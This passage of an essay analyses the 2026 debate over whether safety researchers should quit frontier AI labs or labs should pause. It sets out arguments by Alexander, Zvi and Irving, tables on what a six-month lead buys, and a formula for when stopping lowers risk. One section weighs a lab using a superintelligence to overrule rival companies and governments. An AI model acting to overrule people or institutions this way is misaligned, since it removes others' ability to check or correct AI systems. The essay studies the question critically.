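Alexander answered that he did want a bargain that benefited everyone, but that people who tried for one and failed should not then press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks both American parties are bad, but he would not ask Democrats to drop out and hand the election to Republicans. He also would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or one nuclear power to disarm while its enemies kept their weapons.

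In all these cases the main danger is that the other side wins. A Ukrainian victory would not risk killing every Ukrainian, but by Hubinger's estimate success at Anthropic might kill everyone. The nuclear comparison is closer because the weapons can go off by accident, though a country can keep them for decades without using them.

In one comparison, Ben Pace, a LessWrong writer, imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow the Mexican government and a group of citizens arming itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. He asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. He plainly thinks it should arrest them. But his example includes a government strong enough to stop both sides, and Alexander thinks AI has no equivalent. The citizens' choice is much harder while the cartels are still at large.

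Zvi's argument is partly moral. He says he is not a deontologist, someone who judges acts by rules rather than results, but he thinks building something that might kill everyone is wrong roughly as a matter of rule, and that anyone who does it needs a very good reason. Alexander compared working on frontier AI with using it, since customers help fund the race. Zvi rejects the comparison because one person's subscription has a negligible effect, unlike a researcher's work.

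Zvi concedes what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival depends on Plan C. He accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it, but he thinks the effect of a few more people stopping is unclear, because a single resignation removes very little safety work and may attract a lot of attention. He denies Alexander's claim that people in their circles have reached a consensus in favour of SURA, and says few people hold the full version of the view.

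### A pause that can end

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It would move the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. Other companies could then join, and if they did not, the leading company would resume training.

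This version includes a plan for what happens if the race continues, so it avoids Alexander's main complaint. It would also be easier to organise than a joint pause, since a company could define it to suit its own teams and adapt the definition as others joined. Moving staff to products would bring in money, and alignment researchers could keep studying the company's existing models. Zvi makes a similar point in a heading in *AI #189*: "You can do safety from second place."

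Irving also disputes the idea that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. A company that made a conditional promise would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals will behave, and he says companies tend not to act on such evidence. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because after three months a rival might have delayed one model and announced another, and the company would have to decide whether that counted as joining.

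### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose a careful company is on course, in month 12, to build the first AI that could cause a catastrophe. A careless rival is six months behind and will release its own version as soon as it has one. The table compares four cases. In the third, the rival has already caught up.

| What the careful company does | Who first builds a dangerous AI | Safety work on that AI before its release | When the rival releases its own |
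|---|---|---|---|
| **Continues, and spends three months of its lead on safety** | The careful company, in month 12 | 3 months | Month 18 |
| **Stops now for good** | The rival, in month 18 | None | Month 18 |
| **Continues with no lead** | Both, in month 12 | None, unless it lets the rival release first | Month 12 |
| **Pauses now for three months, then resumes because nobody joined** | The careful company, in month 15 | Up to 3 months | Month 18 |

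Alexander is right that the lead is useful. It lets researchers study the system that worries them for three months and still release it three months before the rival. Without a lead they don't get that time, because any delay puts the careless company in front. Financial Express gives the example of OpenAI testing a model for another six months while Anthropic and Google carry on. In the table, six months would use up the whole lead.

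The last row is almost as good on this measure. The company uses three months of its lead to pause early, in the hope that others will follow, and keeps three for the end. It loses only its margin of safety, since it would have to release in month 18, just as the rival arrived. If it paused for six months and no one followed, it would have no lead left.

But in the first row the rival still releases a dangerous AI in month 18, and three months of careful work at another company will not make that AI safe. The work protects people only if the rival adopts the same safety methods, the careful company's AI helps everyone else defend themselves, or that AI stops the rival from finishing. The third outcome is the most reliable and also the most alarming, because a private company would be using a superintelligence to overrule its competitors and perhaps foreign governments. Habryka accused Alexander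 of planning to "declare the end of history" with a technical advantage of a few months. Defenders of the lead argument should say which of the three outcomes they expect.

Stopping for good also delays the first dangerous AI from month 12 to month 18, which the lead does not do. The delay would be longer if the rival depended on the leader. Followers copy published methods, train their models on the answers of the leader's models and raise money by promising to catch up. If the rival would need 24 months without a leader to follow, governments would have an extra year in which they might agree on a treaty. Zvi thinks that racing obviously uses up valuable time, and that people should debate how much.

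### How likely others would have to be to follow

A company that stops might still make people safer if others followed it. Let *c* be the risk of catastrophe if the company continues and uses its lead well, *s* the risk if it stops and the others carry on, and *g* the risk if its example leads to a general pause. Stopping lowers the overall risk when the chance of a general pause is greater than (*s* − *c*)/(*s* − *g*).

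Take *s* as 40 percent and *g* as 10 percent, both invented:

| Risk if the careful company continues | Chance of a general pause needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|
| **25 percent** | More than 50 percent |
| **35 percent** | More than 17 percent |
| **40 percent** | Any chance at all |

If having a careful company in the lead makes the world much safer, as in the first row, that company should stop only if it expects others to join. In the last row, the company would be no safer a leader than its rivals, perhaps because it would never use its lead to be more cautious, so even a small chance of a general pause would justify stopping. If its racing increases the danger, it should stop whether or not anyone follows. Alexander and his critics therefore disagree mainly about *c* and about how likely a stop is to persuade others.

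Zvi thinks resignations obviously work. Coxon's thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. Zvi gives him and the Hugging Face break-in much of the credit for alarming the companies' employees, the public and Washington. Other departures followed. This is good evidence that Coxon attracted attention, but nobody can separate his influence from that of the break-in, which would have alarmed many people on its own. Later resignations may also get less attention than his.

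It is weaker evidence about companies. No leading company has stopped outright, so nobody has seen whether the others would join it or take its customers. The short and partial pauses of 2026 did not lead to a general pause, though none was an open offer of the kind Irving describes.

In October Zvi reported that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, which he called unfortunate. Whatever the reason, the firings show that a researcher who stays to be present at the critical moment may be fired before it comes.

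### Whether companies have spent their leads on caution

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is the best example so far of a company using a lead this way. Zvi reports in *AI #163* that in April 2026 Anthropic had a model that had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic kept the model from the general public and gave it to cybersecurity companies so they could repair the software before attackers had anything similar. If a rival had been selling an equally capable model, the delay would have protected far fewer people and Anthropic would have lost more customers.

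The example also supports the second of the three ways a lead could protect people, since Anthropic's AI helped others defend themselves. But withholding a product does not show that Anthropic slowed its work on the next one. Anthropic could also afford to wait, because its annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion since the start of the year. OpenAI, by contrast, released Astra in September when its testers could not say whether the model was safe.

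Companies can also dispute whether they have a lead. Anthropic's policy since February has been to pause only if it has a significant lead, and a company that did not want to pause could nearly always find an index on which its lead was insignificant. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored only three points below Anthropic's Fable on a widely used index, although Zvi presumed in *AI #177 Part 2* that the score overstated Kimi K3's ability. In November OpenAI's newest Astra equalled the latest Fable on one index and trailed it by three points on another, according to Zvi in *AI #195*.

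To find out whether leads pay for caution, outsiders would need a record of several things for each major model:

- **Dates:** when the company finished training it, began using it internally and released it.
- **The lead:** how far ahead the company was at the time, on a measure chosen beforehand.
- **The work:** how much computing power and staff time went to safety during the wait, and whether the company was training a successor meanwhile.
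- **Other causes:** whether a shortage of chips, a government order or an unfinished product would explain the delay.

If Alexander is right, companies should wait longer when well ahead than when level with competitors, and should make less progress on the next model while they wait. If they wait equally long, or use a lead to start the next model sooner, then Plan C depends on behaviour that companies have not yet shown. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could collect much of this information and, if the company let them, publish it.

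Each company releases only a few major models a year, so only a very strong pattern would appear quickly. Even a good record would leave some doubt, because delaying a product release is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting to use a superintelligence while a rival is three months from building its own.
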